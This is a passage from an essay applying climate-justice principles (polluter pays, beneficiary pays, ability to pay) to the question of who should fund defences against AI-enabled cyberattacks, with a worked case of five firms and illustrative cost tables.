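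The timing of releases is consistent with either imitation or independent work. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own, and Fasano and colleagues found strong abilities of that kind in GLM-5.3 five months later. That would be a normal interval between two laboratories working on the same problem independently. Ideas also flow from open-weight developers to frontier firms, which read the research those developers publish.

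Frontier firms are likely to argue that an open model would soon have caused the same harm, but this excuse fails if the open model's developer relied on learning from them. Suppose A says that an open model would have had the same abilities within six months, so its own release only made $500 million of spending happen sooner. Bringing that spending forward by six months costs about $12 million at 5% interest, and if A added nothing else, it should pay very little. But if the open model had those abilities only because its developer learned from A, the spending would not have come six months later without A.

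Charging A for everything the imitator does is harder to justify, because D chose to build and release its model. For any harm that needed both the frontier firms' work and the imitator's, a fair rule is to split the cost equally between them. The averaging method used earlier for two equal models would give the same split. The table applies this rule to the $3 billion that C and D add, using three guesses about how much of it depended on frontier work.

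| Part of C's and D's $3bn that depended on frontier work | Moved to A and B | A and B each owe |
|---|---|---|
| None | nil | $1.5bn |
| Half | $0.75bn | $1.875bn |
| All | $1.5bn | $2.25bn |

Even if C and D could have done nothing without the frontier firms, A and B together would owe $4.5 billion, not $6 billion. The middle row is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true figure.

How an imitator obtained the knowledge should also matter. If A published a method that it knew would help attackers, it has little reason to object to paying a share. If D copied A's model through thousands of false accounts that A worked hard to block, A is more like someone whose locked-up gun was stolen. The strict principle might still count A as a contributor, but many people would make D pay the whole cost. The economic principle supports some charge to A in both cases, because a charge would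 give A a reason to guard its models better.

### When one rescuer walks away

One can also accept that D alone owes the $2 billion and still ask A to pay it. A would then be *taking up the slack*, which is what philosophers call doing more than one's fair share because others do not do theirs.

Two strangers pass a pond where two children are drowning. Each stranger could easily save one child, or both with a little more effort. One pulls a child out, and the other walks away. Does the rescuer have to go back for the second child?

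Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), holds that people never have to do more good than they would have to do if everyone did their part. Murphy sees helping others as a shared project and thinks it unfair for one person's burden to grow because another shirks. The unfairness is easier to see if ten children are drowning and nine of the ten adults present leave. The tenth would have to go in ten times, nine of them only because the others shirked. But if there are two children and two adults, and one adult leaves, Murphy's view implies that the other may stop after saving one child, which is hard to accept. Murphy's answer is roughly that somebody who could watch the second child drown would be appallingly callous, but that this is a fault of character and not a failure to do one's share.

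David Miller sets a similar limit for a different reason in *Taking Up the Slack?* (2011). He argues that justice requires only a fair share from each person, and that the second child's claim of justice is against the adult who left. The adult who stayed has a strong humanitarian reason to go back in, but nobody may force him to. This matters for AI because a levy is compulsory. On Miller's view, a state could ask A to pay D's $2 billion voluntarily but could not require it to.

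Several philosophers disagree with Miller. Anja Karnein argues in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that fairness is a matter between the two adults. The rescuer who stayed can rightly be angry with the one who left, but the child has done nothing wrong and should not suffer because one of them left. Zofia Stemplowska argues in *Doing More Than One's Fair Share* (2016) that doing the share someone else left undone can be a duty of justice, which would remove Miller's reason for leaving it to the rescuer's conscience.

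Sabine Hohl and Dominic Roser apply the question to climate in *Stepping in for the Polluters?* (2011). They think that countries willing to cut their emissions have a reason to cut further when others refuse, because dangerous climate change violates people's human rights. They admit this is unfair to the willing countries, but do not think the unfairness is decisive when the alternative is to leave the victims unprotected. They also answer the objection that stepping in is useless because the others will then do even less.

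The critics have the stronger argument about the pond. A child's life matters far more than the inconvenience of a second swim, and the child is the last person who should suffer for the other adult's selfishness. Murphy's point becomes stronger as the burden on the rescuer grows, and most people would agree that after some number of trips the tenth adult may stop.

But in the pond case, unlike the worked case, neither adult put the children in the water. In a closer version, A and D have each knocked a child into the pond, while E, who has knocked nobody in, is standing on the bank. All three can swim. A pulls out the child it knocked in, and D runs off. A should certainly help the second child, but so should E, because a child is drowning and both of them can swim. A had a particular duty to rescue the first child because it knocked that child in, but this does not make the second child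 A's responsibility any more than E's.

Caney's example of a duty to help works in the same way. If someone in the next seat suddenly falls ill, a person well placed to help should do so, even though they did not cause the illness. That duty depends on being able to help, and it applies equally to someone who made a different person ill last week.

The duty of those who caused a harm therefore does not extend to harm that others caused. The duty to take up the slack is a duty to give aid, and it falls on everyone who can afford to. In the worked case, that means A and E, with surpluses of $30 billion and $20 billion, and ordinary taxpayers. B has no surplus, which in the story corresponds to being unable to swim. Yet the proposal to charge frontier firms for all of AI's effects would double B's bill and charge E nothing. Its payers are chosen by what they caused, but the argument for the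 extra charge is about who can help.

This problem tends to be easy to miss in the climate debate, because the countries that Hohl and Roser think should step in are mostly both rich and heavy emitters. Their conclusion is plausible for those countries whether wealth or emissions justifies it, but B and E each have only one of these features.

Someone could reply that A should go into the pond before E, because a person who has just knocked a child in has less right to complain about getting wet. That seems reasonable if A was careless. It is less convincing if A took proper care and the first child's fall was an accident, and a strict levy charges careful firms too. At most, the reply shows that A should pay D's $2 billion before E does, and it gives no reason for B to pay.

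The pond also differs from a country in that only a few people are there to help. Karnein's argument shows that a hospital should not go unprotected just because D won't pay, but it doesn't show that A must fill the gap when a state with 50 million taxpayers could raise the $2 billion by taxing each of them $40.

Making frontier firms cover the shares that others leave unpaid may also encourage others to leave more unpaid. D pays nothing now, so D's behaviour might not change much. But if the law makes frontier firms pay for the harm that open-weight models do, a domestic developer could avoid a bill by publishing a new model's parameters instead of selling access to it, and a published model can't be withdrawn. To prevent this, a government would have to keep charging every open-weight developer within its reach, including C and companies like Amazon, before it asked anyone to cover the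 rest.

### Reclaiming the money

If A pays part of D's share, D still owes it. A rescuer who ruins a $300 coat saving the second child can fairly ask for $300 from the adult who ran off. Murphy and Miller could agree with Karnein about this, because all three think the shirker has acted badly. Reclaiming the money also makes taking up the slack less unfair, because A is then only lending it.

Friedman suggests something similar as one option for shared residual liability. The other firms' payments could be loans that the firm responsible for the catastrophe has to repay over time. This could work for B if A covered its $1.5 billion this year and B repaid A once it became profitable. The state could similarly let C pay this year's $1 billion in instalments of $100 million, though C would owe another bill next year.

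It would work badly for D's share. No court that A could use has power over D, so A could not force D to repay money it never agreed to borrow. The state is in a stronger position because it can tax D's domestic sales, seize D's domestic assets, or raise the debt in trade talks. It makes more sense for the state to cover D's share and pursue D itself. If the state does make A advance some of the money, it should pass on to A whatever it recovers. For example, if A advanced $500 million and a tax on D's sales later brought in $300 million, A should get the $300 million back.

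Any such claim needs a figure for D's share, which D will dispute. A would have to prove in detail what the state had only estimated, and would have less power than the state to demand evidence. A tax would be easier for the state, which can set it by law without proving how much harm D did.

The state has hardly anyone from whom to reclaim the $4 billion that AI did not cause. That money has to come from people who did not cause the threat, chosen either because they gained from AI or because they can afford to pay.

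## The beneficiary pays principle

Under the beneficiary pays principle, those who gained from a harmful activity must pay, whether or not they caused the harm. In the worked case, retailer E would have to pay even though it only uses AI, and firm B would not because it loses money. Philosophers who accept the principle disagree about whether the activity has to be wrong for the principle to apply, and how much an AI company owes depends heavily on the answer.

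### Wrongs, innocent mistakes and free-riding

The narrowest version of the principle covers only gains from injustice. In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, Butt defends the view that people can owe something to the victims of an injustice because they gained from it, even if they had no say in the matter. David Miller had already listed several ties that can make someone responsible for putting a harm right, such as having caused it or being able to help, and Butt adds having gained from it. In an earlier example of Butt's, four self-sufficient people each own a quarter of a remote island. One of them wrongs another, and a third, who had no part in it, ends up richer. If the victim loses 100 sacks of grain and the innocent neighbour gains 60, the neighbour owes at most 60, because anything more would be compensation for a harm he neither caused nor gained from.

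Under this version, a government can charge firm A only for what it gained from a wrong. Suppose A should have let only vetted customers use its model's hacking abilities, but didn't, and earned an extra $2 billion a year as a result. That $2 billion came from a wrong, and A can keep the other $18 billion of its yearly gain. If A took every reasonable precaution, the only wrongdoers are the attackers, and A earns almost nothing from them.

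A broader version covers gains from harmful activity that was nobody's fault. Christian Barry and Robert Kirby, in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* (2017), describe two villages that fish in the same river. The upstream village catches more than it needs and stores the surplus in snow, and neither village can know that the fish could run out. When they run out, the downstream village goes hungry. Barry and Kirby think the upstream villagers should hand over some of the stored fish, although they did nothing blameworthy, and that a neighbouring town that had received the fish as a present should do the same.

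Edward Page's *Give It Up for Climate Change* (2012) defends a similar view under the name "unjust enrichment". As Heyward (2021) explains in *Is the beneficiary pays principle essential in climate justice?*, this view requires a country that grew rich by burning fossil fuels to give up its gains until it has repaired the harm or has no gains left. It can stop earlier if paying would cause great hardship or endanger just institutions. On this version, A could have to give up all of its $20 billion, however careful it was.

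The third version relies on free-riding, which means taking a benefit and leaving other people to pay for it. Axel Gosseries, in *Historical Emissions and Free-Riding* (2004), accepts that earlier polluters may not have been morally responsible for the harm they did, and that their descendants cannot be responsible for it either. The descendants may still owe compensation if they enjoy the proceeds while others suffer the damage. Gosseries contrasts two views of free-riding that lead to different amounts of compensation. In a simple case, a passenger who dodges a $3 fare for a ride worth $10 to him could owe either $3 or $10.

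The price E pays for AI doesn't include the $6 billion a year that AI adds to the cost of defence. If E accounts for 1% of all AI use, its unpaid share of that cost is $60 million, far less than its gain of $10 billion.

### Why climate ethics adopted the principle

The polluter pays principle is hard to apply across generations because some of the polluters are gone. Gosseries, in *Past Emissions and Distributive Climate Duties*, describes beneficiary pays as one proposed alternative. Under it, a government could bill people who live on the fortune made by a mill whose owner died in 1880. Another attraction, which Barry and Kirby mention, is that benefit can be easier to show than harm. One person's driving probably makes no difference to the climate, so it is hard to show that the driver has harmed anyone, but easy to show that the driver has gained from cheap fuel.

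Most AI developers still exist and are solvent, but the principle could help with the other two gaps, where the developer is foreign or the model can't be identified. Suppose a domestic bank runs foreign developer D's published model on its own computers and saves $300 million a year. The state can collect from the bank even though it can't collect from D. It also doesn't have to find out which model the attackers used against Britain's benefits system, because the bank's gain is the same whether they used D's model or A's. Beneficiary pays therefore avoids the hardest measurement in polluter pays, each developer's share of the threat. However, it requires measuring each party's gain and explaining why a gain should create a debt at all.

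### Gains and harms with a common source

Huseby, in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015), rejects the principle both for climate and in general. Huseby argues that there may be good reasons for a rich beneficiary to help a victim, but that many of them have nothing to do with having benefited. In an example from the philosopher Carl Knight, a dying wrongdoer harms one person in a way that happens to enrich another. Someone else is just as badly off as the victim, but because of a natural event. The enriched person can help either of them, and it isn't obvious why the victim should come first.

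Defence costs raise the question of whether A should help a hospital that spent $300,000 guarding against AI-enabled attacks before one that spent $300,000 after a flood, since both were unlucky and neither chose the expense. A similar objection concerns who pays. If another retailer gained $10 billion a year from a change in fashion, it would owe nothing, even though it was just as lucky as E.

Barry and Kirby reply that people do have duties to particular victims. If a law firm's senior lawyers hold women back, the men promoted as a result owe something to those women, rather than to anybody who has had bad luck. The political theorist Göran Duus-Otterström explains why with a simpler case. Ada steals $100 from Bob, gives it to Clare, who knows nothing of the theft, and disappears. Somebody else has stolen $100 from David. Duus-Otterström sees two reasons why the money, if Clare gives it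 up, should go to Bob rather than David.

One reason for Clare to return the $100 to Bob is that Ada may have meant to hurt Bob and enrich Clare, and only returning the money to Bob defeats both aims. The other is that the money would be Bob's if the theft had not happened. Duus-Otterström extends this second reason to gains that were never anyone's property. In one example, a bribed committee gives Sam a job that Adam would otherwise have got, and Sam would otherwise have taken a job that paid 20% less. Adam never owned the salary, but it would have gone to him, so Sam has a reason to give the difference to Adam in particular. Duus-Otterström calls this *weak restitution* and does not treat it as decisive, since somebody else's basic needs can easily outweigh it.

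Neither reason supports charging A for its ordinary income. A had no plan to hurt hospitals. Its customers paid for translation, programming and medical diagnosis, and if the attacks stopped, that money would still go to A and none of it to hospitals. The gain and the harm come from different uses of the same model. The link between gain and harm is closer in the climate version of the argument, because burning the same coal produces both a power station's electricity and its smoke.

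Free-riding fits A and E better. However useful their services are, both pay less than the full cost of what they do, because hospitals and taxpayers pay for the defences. But the natural remedy is to pay the unpaid cost, which for E would be $60 million. This reasoning does not easily justify a bill based on all that E has gained.

Matthew Lindauer and Christian Barry tested whether ordinary people share the intuition behind the principle. They ran four experiments with Americans recruited online, each with between 42 and 48 participants after exclusions. Participants divided $10,000 of innocently received benefits among the beneficiary and people who had lost out in different ways. In the first experiment, they gave significantly more to the victim of the injustice than to a person who had merely been unfortunate. About seven in ten of those who gave money away favoured the victim, and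 the second experiment produced a similar majority. The third and fourth experiments had four possible recipients instead of three. The average sums again differed significantly, but the split between participants who favoured the victim and those who favoured the unfortunate person was too close to rule out chance.

The results are evidence that people other than the philosophers who defend the principle share the intuition. They are weaker evidence that the intuition is right, and the samples were small. The experiments also concerned injustice, so they provide little evidence about a careful firm whose customers were mostly honest.

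Fornaroli accepts the principle's conclusions but argues, in *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025), that it can be defended only as a principle of distributive justice, which concerns how much everyone should have, and not of corrective justice, which concerns putting wrongs right. If so, it may be hard to explain why A's money should go to hospitals facing attackers before hospitals facing floods.

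### Heyward's doubts

Heyward accepts that people can owe something because they benefited from injustice, but doubts that theories of climate justice need the beneficiary pays principle. Some theories use it to limit how much excusably ignorant polluters owe, but Heyward would base that limit on the polluters' ability to pay.

Christian Baatz, another climate ethicist, would make beneficiaries pay only when polluters have paid all they can and some harm remains. Heyward asks why beneficiaries should wait. If a company has no right to its gain, it should give it up whether or not the polluters have paid. If it has a right to the gain, the polluters' failure to pay does not obviously remove that right. A defender of Baatz could answer that victims who have been fully compensated by polluters have no complaint against beneficiaries, which seems right for a hospital that has got all its money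 back.

Page gives the principle the leading role, partly because nobody can trace a given country's suffering to another country's emissions, so Page finds it hard to say that any country polluted at another's expense. Yet Page also says that rich countries gained at the expense of poor ones, which can no longer industrialise on cheap coal without adding to the damage. Heyward points out that the harm is floods and droughts in the first claim but lost opportunities in the second. If the harm is floods and droughts, beneficiary pays also requires tracing it to particular countries' emissions. If the harm is lost opportunities, emissions records show who caused it, and polluter pays would work just as well.

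A government could make the same mistake with AI if it gave up on tracing attacks to A's model and then charged A for profiting at hospitals' expense. To justify that charge, it would have to show that AI raised hospitals' costs, and the same evidence would support charging developers as polluters, at least as a group. Beneficiary pays still has one practical advantage, because a government can divide the bill according to each developer's gains without knowing how much of the threat each model caused.

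### Compared with what?

Caney defines a beneficiary as someone who is better off than they would otherwise have been. He notes that in the climate case this has the odd consequence that nobody now alive has benefited from the industrial revolution. Without it, different people would have met and had different children, so the people now alive would not have existed. The problem hardly arises for AI, since E and its shareholders existed before the technology.

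There are still several positions E could have been in. The table gives invented figures for three of them.

| What the comparison assumes | E's yearly gain |
|---|---|
| E has no AI but its rivals do | $10bn |
| No retailer has AI | $2bn |
| E has AI and pays its share of the defence costs | $0.06bn |

Much of the $10 billion in the worked case is business E would lose to rivals if it alone gave up AI. If no retailer had AI, E and its rivals would all have higher costs, and E would keep most of its customers.

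Butt answers by comparing the actual world with one in which everyone involved had dealt with each other justly. An underpaid labourer may be better off than if he had no job at all, but he doesn't count as a beneficiary of exploitation, because a fair employer would have paid him more. This comparison gives the bottom row of the table if E is better off than it would be in a fair world only because it doesn't pay for the defence its use of AI makes necessary.

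Barry and Kirby think no single comparison covers every case. Some white South African businesses profited from apartheid but said they would have made more money if it had never existed. Even if that is true, it seems right to ask them to help the regime's victims. Barry and Kirby therefore suggest that people can also count as beneficiaries if a process caused them to have something good, even if they would have been better off without it. This makes beneficiaries easier to identify but their gains harder to measure. E has certainly had something good from AI, but without a comparison we can't calculate how much E should pay.

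### Revenue, profit or share value

Revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, but adding it up across companies counts the same money several times. If a customer pays an AI company $100, the AI company pays a cloud company $60 of that for computing, and the cloud company pays a chipmaker $30 of that for chips, the three companies have $190 of revenue from one $100 sale. Profit avoids this because each company counts only what it keeps, but companies can reduce their reported profits by spending more on research or moving income abroad.

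B has no profit, but suppose the value of its shares rises by $30 billion in a year because investors expect it to make money later. On this measure, B has gained more than A's $20 billion and would owe a great deal. But the gain may vanish if the shares fall, and the state would then have to decide whether to give refunds. Share prices also reflect expected future profits, so a state that charged for both the rise and the later profits would charge twice for much of the same gain. Profit is probably the best of the three measures for a yearly levy, with a separate charge on owners when they sell their shares at a gain.

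A hospital can be both a victim and a beneficiary of AI. If it saves $200,000 a year by using AI for paperwork but spends $300,000 on defences, it is $100,000 worse off, and charging it would make little sense. Caney raises a general version of this problem, that the costs of industrialisation and of dealing with climate change may be greater than many people's gains. Barry and Kirby reply that the cost of the remedy should not count, because leaving beneficiaries with no net gain is partly the point of making them pay. Their reply works for E, but the hospital's $300,000 is the harm itself, which any sensible version of the principle would count.

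### The bill and everyone it could reach

In the worked case, the state can charge three parties that gained from AI. Together they gain $31 billion a year, and each pays a share of the cost equal to its share of that gain. The last column covers only the $6 billion of the programme's cost that AI made necessary.

| Party | Yearly gain from AI | Bill for the whole $10bn | Bill for the AI-enabled $6bn |
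|---|---|---|---|
| A, frontier firm | $20bn | $6.45bn | $3.87bn |
| B, frontier firm | $5bn loss | nil | nil |
| C, small domestic open-weight developer | $1bn | $0.32bn | $0.19bn |
| D, foreign developer | $4bn | out of reach | out of reach |
| E, retailer that only uses AI | $10bn | $3.23bn | $1.94bn |

The bill for the whole programme covers its cost without anyone paying more than they gained. But $4 billion of that cost comes from ordinary criminals, hostile states and disease, and nobody in the table gained from those, so strictly the principle supports only the last column. D pays nothing, which raises the other bills. If the state could collect from D, D would owe $1.14 billion of the $10 billion and A's bill would fall to $5.71 billion.

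Under the strict polluter-pays principle, A and B owed $1.5 billion each. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, A owes more than four times as much and B owes nothing, although their models add equally to the threat. A also gets almost no credit for safeguards. If it spends $400 million on screening its users, its gain falls to $19.6 billion and its bill for the whole programme drops by about $45 million, no matter how many attackers it turns away.

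A government that applied the principle consistently would also have to charge companies outside the table. A domestic chip maker that earned $30 billion from selling to AI developers would be the largest beneficiary. It would owe $4.92 billion of the $10 billion, and A's bill would fall to $3.28 billion. Cloud companies, law firms that draft contracts with AI and banks that run published models would also owe something.

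So would most of the more than one billion people who use AI. If 50 million of them live in this state and each gains $100 a year in saved time, their total gain is $5 billion. If they were added to the original table, they would owe $1.39 billion in total, or about $28 each. Collecting $28 from each of them is possible, but it would look much like an ordinary tax. The principle therefore gives little support to charging only a few frontier firms, though it can justify charging A more than most because A gained more.

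Butt's principle concerns what beneficiaries ought to do, which Butt keeps separate from whether a state may tax them. E's directors could accept that they owe hospitals something and still object to a compulsory bill of $3.23 billion, because most of E's AI income came from running its warehouses better.

### Profits from selling defence

The link between gain and harm is much closer for companies that sell protection. Suppose a security company supplies 1,000 hospitals with network monitoring for $100,000 a year each. New AI models make attacks more common, demand rises, and the company raises its price to $150,000 for the same software. It earns an extra $50 million a year, which the hospitals would have kept if the threat had not grown.

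This is close to weak restitution. Duus-Otterström discusses a case from Bashshar Haydar and Gerhard Øverland in which one country invades another and destroys its oil facilities. The price of oil rises, so a third country that also produces oil earns more. Haydar and Øverland think the third country has no special duty to the victim. Duus-Otterström disagrees, because the extra revenue would have gone to the victim without the invasion. The argument is stronger for the security company than for the oil producer, because the company's extra revenue comes directly from the hospitals.

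Heyward ends with the related suggestion that the principle's one distinctive use in climate justice might be to deal with gains from climate change itself, rather than gains from burning fuel. Neither polluter pays nor ability to pay singles out a farmer whose land has become more fertile because the weather is warmer. Polluter pays also doesn't single out the security company, which did nothing to increase the threat.

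However, many people, such as doctors, make a living from other people's misfortunes without owing anything back. *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* starts from the intuition that some people who gain from injustice, including the news media, are entitled to keep their gains. It proposes to explain this with the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes what people intend from what they merely foresee. A security company that foresees attacks and sells protection against them has done nothing wrong. It has a good claim to its normal fee, but a weaker claim to an extra $50 million for the same software.

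A frontier firm that sells protection is like a doctor who treats an infection he helped to spread, because its own models helped to create the demand. If $1 billion of A's yearly gain comes from security tools, and AI accounts for 60% of the threat, as in the worked case, then about $600 million of that gain might be due to the rise in the threat. Letting A keep the $600 million would also give it slightly less reason to make its models safe, since successful attacks help sell its tools.

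The principle is strongest here, but it doesn't raise much money. The $600 million would pay for 6% of the defence programme. The other $19 billion of A's gain comes from useful services, where the argument is weaker.

### What the winners owe, and to whom

In *What do climate change winners owe, and to whom?*, Mintz-Woo and Leroux (2021) sort gains into four kinds. Polluters gain by leaving others to bear the cost of their emissions. Their heirs and successors gain by inheriting the proceeds. *Passive* winners gain from the changed climate while carrying on as before, and *active* winners gain by doing something new in response to it.

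A farmer can have several kinds of gain at once. In one example, a farmer inherits $50,000 that a relative made from oil. Warmer weather would have brought in an extra $10,000 a year with the old crops, but the farmer switches to crops that suit the new climate and earns an extra $25,000 instead. Of that $25,000, $10,000 is a passive gain and $15,000 is an active gain.

Mintz-Woo and Leroux think that active winners should keep their gains, partly because they have earned them. They also worry that if the state took all the profit from an invention that helps people cope with heat, it would discourage people from inventing the next one. The same concern applies to a company that spends $60 million developing a tool to find and repair hospitals' security flaws, hoping to earn $100 million from it. Passive winners need no encouragement, because by definition they would have done the same thing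 anyway.

For businesses, Mintz-Woo and Leroux suggest counting gains from changes in price and quantity as passive, and gains from entering a new market or developing a new product as active. The security company's $50 million would be passive under this test. But security companies constantly update their software and could call the latest update a new product. A state could limit such claims by looking at what hospitals pay for services they already had. Mintz-Woo and Leroux would also let the protection for active gains fade over time.

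Mintz-Woo and Leroux argue that passive winners should pay their gains to the polluters, provided that the polluters have first compensated everybody they harmed. They reason that if polluters must pay for the bad side effects of what they do, they should also receive something for the good ones, or they will have the wrong incentives. They call this the "Polluter Pays, Then Receives" principle.

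The arithmetic makes some sense of the idea that a security company should pay an AI firm for making hospitals less safe, although the idea sounds perverse. Suppose A's new model forces hospitals to spend another $300 million. Of this, $250 million pays for extra engineers and equipment, and $50 million is the security company's extra profit on its old software.

| | Hospitals | Security company | A |
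|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's release | –$300m | +$50m | nil |
| After A compensates the hospitals | nil | +$50m | –$300m |
| After the security company pays A | nil | nil | –$250m |

A ends up paying $250 million, which is what the extra defence cost the country in labour and equipment. The other $50 million only moved from the hospitals to the security company. If A paid the full $300 million, it would pay more than society lost.

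The argument assumes that releasing the model was permissible. If A was reckless, a payment to A would be much harder to defend. Mintz-Woo and Leroux also give the victims' claims priority. If the polluter has disappeared or refuses to pay, the passive winners owe the victims their gains instead. If the polluter is willing to pay but too poor, as B might be, the money goes first to compensating the victims, and the polluter receives only what is left.

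A's own security tools are new products, so A could claim the $600 million as an active gain. That claim is reasonable if A has already paid for the harm its models cause, since it would then have no financial reason to welcome a greater threat. Until A has paid, hospitals have the better claim to the money.

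## The ability to pay principle

The ability to pay principle considers only how much each party can afford, not who caused a harm or who gained from it. As Henry Shue (1999) stated it, when parties all have to contribute to a common project, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. In Caney's version, the duty to deal with a problem falls on the wealthy and grows with their wealth.

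The difference between the two versions matters when a company denies that it has any duty to contribute. Shue's version covers how contributors should divide a bill but not who must contribute, whereas under Caney's version anyone wealthy must. Retailer E could accept Shue's version and still say that defending hospitals is not its project. That reply would be weak, though, because every company in a country depends on the country's hospitals, electricity and water.

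### Someone blameless pays either way

Caney applies the ability to pay principle only to the Remainder, the harm left over once every polluter who can fairly be charged has paid. A wealthy company asked to pay for the Remainder can therefore rightly object that it did not cause this harm. Caney replies that there are only three options: the rich pay, the poor pay, or nobody pays and the victims bear the harm. Every option burdens people who are not at fault, so blamelessness is not a special reason to spare the rich.

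The choice then depends on who has the least to complain about. In the worked case, $4 billion of the defence programme's cost is not due to AI. Firm A and retailer E could pay that from their combined surplus of $50 billion. If the 10 million poorest households paid it, each would lose $400, perhaps a month's food. If nobody paid, some hospitals would have no defence against ordinary criminals, and their patients would suffer. Caney thinks it perverse to charge the poor when others could pay and still live very well, and unfair to abandon the victims. The rich can pay without giving up anything they could reasonably insist on keeping.

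Governments have already chosen, to some extent, to leave victims unprotected. In *Who Pays for Cyberwar?*, Blakeley (2026) argues that large companies can afford both good security and the losses when it fails, while older people, small businesses and underfunded public services cannot. Blakeley also cites a finding that 19% of British adults avoid some online activities because they fear scams, a harm from weak defences that does not appear in any budget.

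Caney's argument is a good answer to the complaint about fault, but only where no polluter can pay. If firm D caused $2 billion of the cost and the state could collect from it, the state would have a fourth option that burdens nobody blameless. The argument also doesn't establish which rich people or companies should pay, since it supports charging A no more than it supports charging an equally rich bank, or a surgeon with a large house.

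### The bill on reachable surplus

The table divides the $10 billion cost of the programme in proportion to each party's surplus from all its business. The last column adds a domestic bank with a $40 billion surplus and no involvement in AI.

| Party | Yearly surplus | Bill | Bill if the bank also pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, frontier firm | $30bn | $5.88bn | $3.30bn |
| B, frontier firm | nil | nil | nil |
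| C, small domestic open-weight developer | $1bn | $0.20bn | $0.11bn |
| D, foreign developer | $4bn | out of reach | out of reach |
| E, retailer that only uses AI | $20bn | $3.92bn | $2.20bn |
| Bank | $40bn | – | $4.40bn |

Without the bank, A, C and E each pay about 20% of their surplus. Many people think the richest should pay a higher percentage as well as a larger sum. If the state exempted the first $5 billion of each company's surplus, C would owe nothing, E would owe $3.75 billion and A would owe $6.25 billion. Caney's statement of the principle is consistent with both the roughly equal percentages and the exemption.

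A would owe the same $5.88 billion if it had made its money in a business other than AI, and B owes nothing although its models add as much to the threat as A's. Under the pure principle there is no reason to leave the bank out of the table, and once included it owes more than anyone. The principle also gives A almost no reason to be careful. If A spent $400 million on screening its users, its bill would fall by about $33 million because its surplus would be smaller, whether or not the screening worked.

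### Wealth with a harmful past

Caney accepts that completely ignoring history conflicts with a deep moral conviction, so he amends the principle. Under his version, the wealthy should still cover the Remainder, but those whose wealth came about in ways that endangered the climate should cover more of it than other wealthy people.

To defend this, Caney compares two equally rich people, one whose fortune came from a process with excessive emissions and one whose fortune did not. Both can object that taxing the rich slows economic growth and restricts their liberty. Only the second can add that they are entitled to the money because it came about justly, so the first has less cause for complaint. The same applies to people who inherited a fortune that came from excessive emissions, even if they polluted nothing themselves.

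Someone whose wealth did not come from harming others still has to pay something. Caney argues that harming people is wrong because it leaves them unable to pursue their basic interests. Anyone who cares about those interests also has a reason to help people whose interests are threatened by something else, provided helping does not demand too much of them.

In the worked case, $20 billion of A's $30 billion surplus comes from AI. Suppose the state double-counts each dollar a developer makes from AI, because its models add to the threat. A's bill rises from $5.88 billion to $6.94 billion, C's rises to $0.28 billion and E's falls to $2.78 billion. The doubling is arbitrary. Caney admits that the principle needs a formula for how much more the first group should pay, but does not supply one.

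A bigger difficulty with using this version against AI firms is that Caney extends it beyond climate damage. A family that grew rich from the slave trade cannot claim to be entitled to its money either, so his final version asks more of everyone whose wealth came about *unjustly*, in whatever way. A would then pay extra only if it did something unjust, and it may not have if it released its models carefully and lawfully. If A did nothing unjust and E grew rich by cheating its suppliers, E should pay the higher rate for hospitals' network monitoring and A the lower one.

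The injustice critics most often allege against AI firms has little to do with cyberattacks. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *Sharing the Algorithm* that developers built their models using millions of copyrighted works without permission. If that was unjust, Caney's final version of the principle would make A pay more for hospital security because it used novelists' work without permission. Whether it was unjust is disputed, and Faivre and Cen note that a court held that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use.

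A could also restore its claim to its money. If it had already paid $1.5 billion as a polluter, it would have made up for the harm behind its AI income. Raising its share of the Remainder because of that harm would then charge it twice.

### Rich companies that lose money

A frontier AI firm can look very rich by revenue and very poor by profit. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability". Its operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the previous one (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI models run on, had a net income of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter.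 If ability to pay is measured by profit, Nvidia should pay a great deal and OpenAI should pay nothing.

A company's losses may reflect a choice to spend on growth rather than an inability to pay. Suppose a frontier AI firm takes in $15 billion a year and spends $20 billion, including $12 billion on training its next models. Without that training, it would have a surplus of $7 billion. A family that spends all its income on rent and food has no similar choice and cannot pay a tax bill. Still, the firm has already spent the money, so it could pay a large bill only by training less or raising more from investors.

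Cash raised from investors is a poor measure of wealth. If investors give B $30 billion, it can easily pay $1.5 billion. But B has given them shares in return, so its existing owners may be no richer than before, just as a hospital that borrows $30 million for a new wing is no richer. A firm's loss can also differ from the cash it spends. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, makes this point about OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss, which also excludes $2.6 billion that the company paid its staff in shares.

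Share value gives the opposite result to profit. OpenAI loses more than $10 billion a quarter, but by share value it is one of the richest companies in the world. It was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion when it sells shares to the public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A charge of 0.1% of OpenAI's value would be $1.25 billion.

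But that value belongs to the shareholders, so it is unclear whether a company has any ability to pay apart from its owners. Caney counts corporations among those with a duty to pay, since they can possess wealth. Yet the main reason for charging the rich is that they can lose money without losing anything important. A company has no standard of living to lose, so the wealth of its owners matters instead. Suppose E belongs to a pension fund for 5 million retired shop workers, while B belongs to 200 very wealthy investors. E's bill of $3.92 billion would cost each pensioner $784 if the fund passed it on, and B's owners would pay nothing.

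A company's surplus is only a rough guide to what its owners can afford to pay. Taxing that surplus may still be the best a government can do when the owners live abroad or hold their shares through several other companies. Where the government can tax the owners directly, the ability-to-pay principle gives it more reason to tax them than to tax the company.

### Taxes paid in shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a way to tax companies with high valuations and low profits. An AI firm would pay a one-time tax by issuing new shares to a public fund. Technology companies often make losses for years and pay little income tax until they dominate their market, as Amazon and Uber did. The government could collect a tax in shares before the company makes a profit, and the company would not need to pay any cash.

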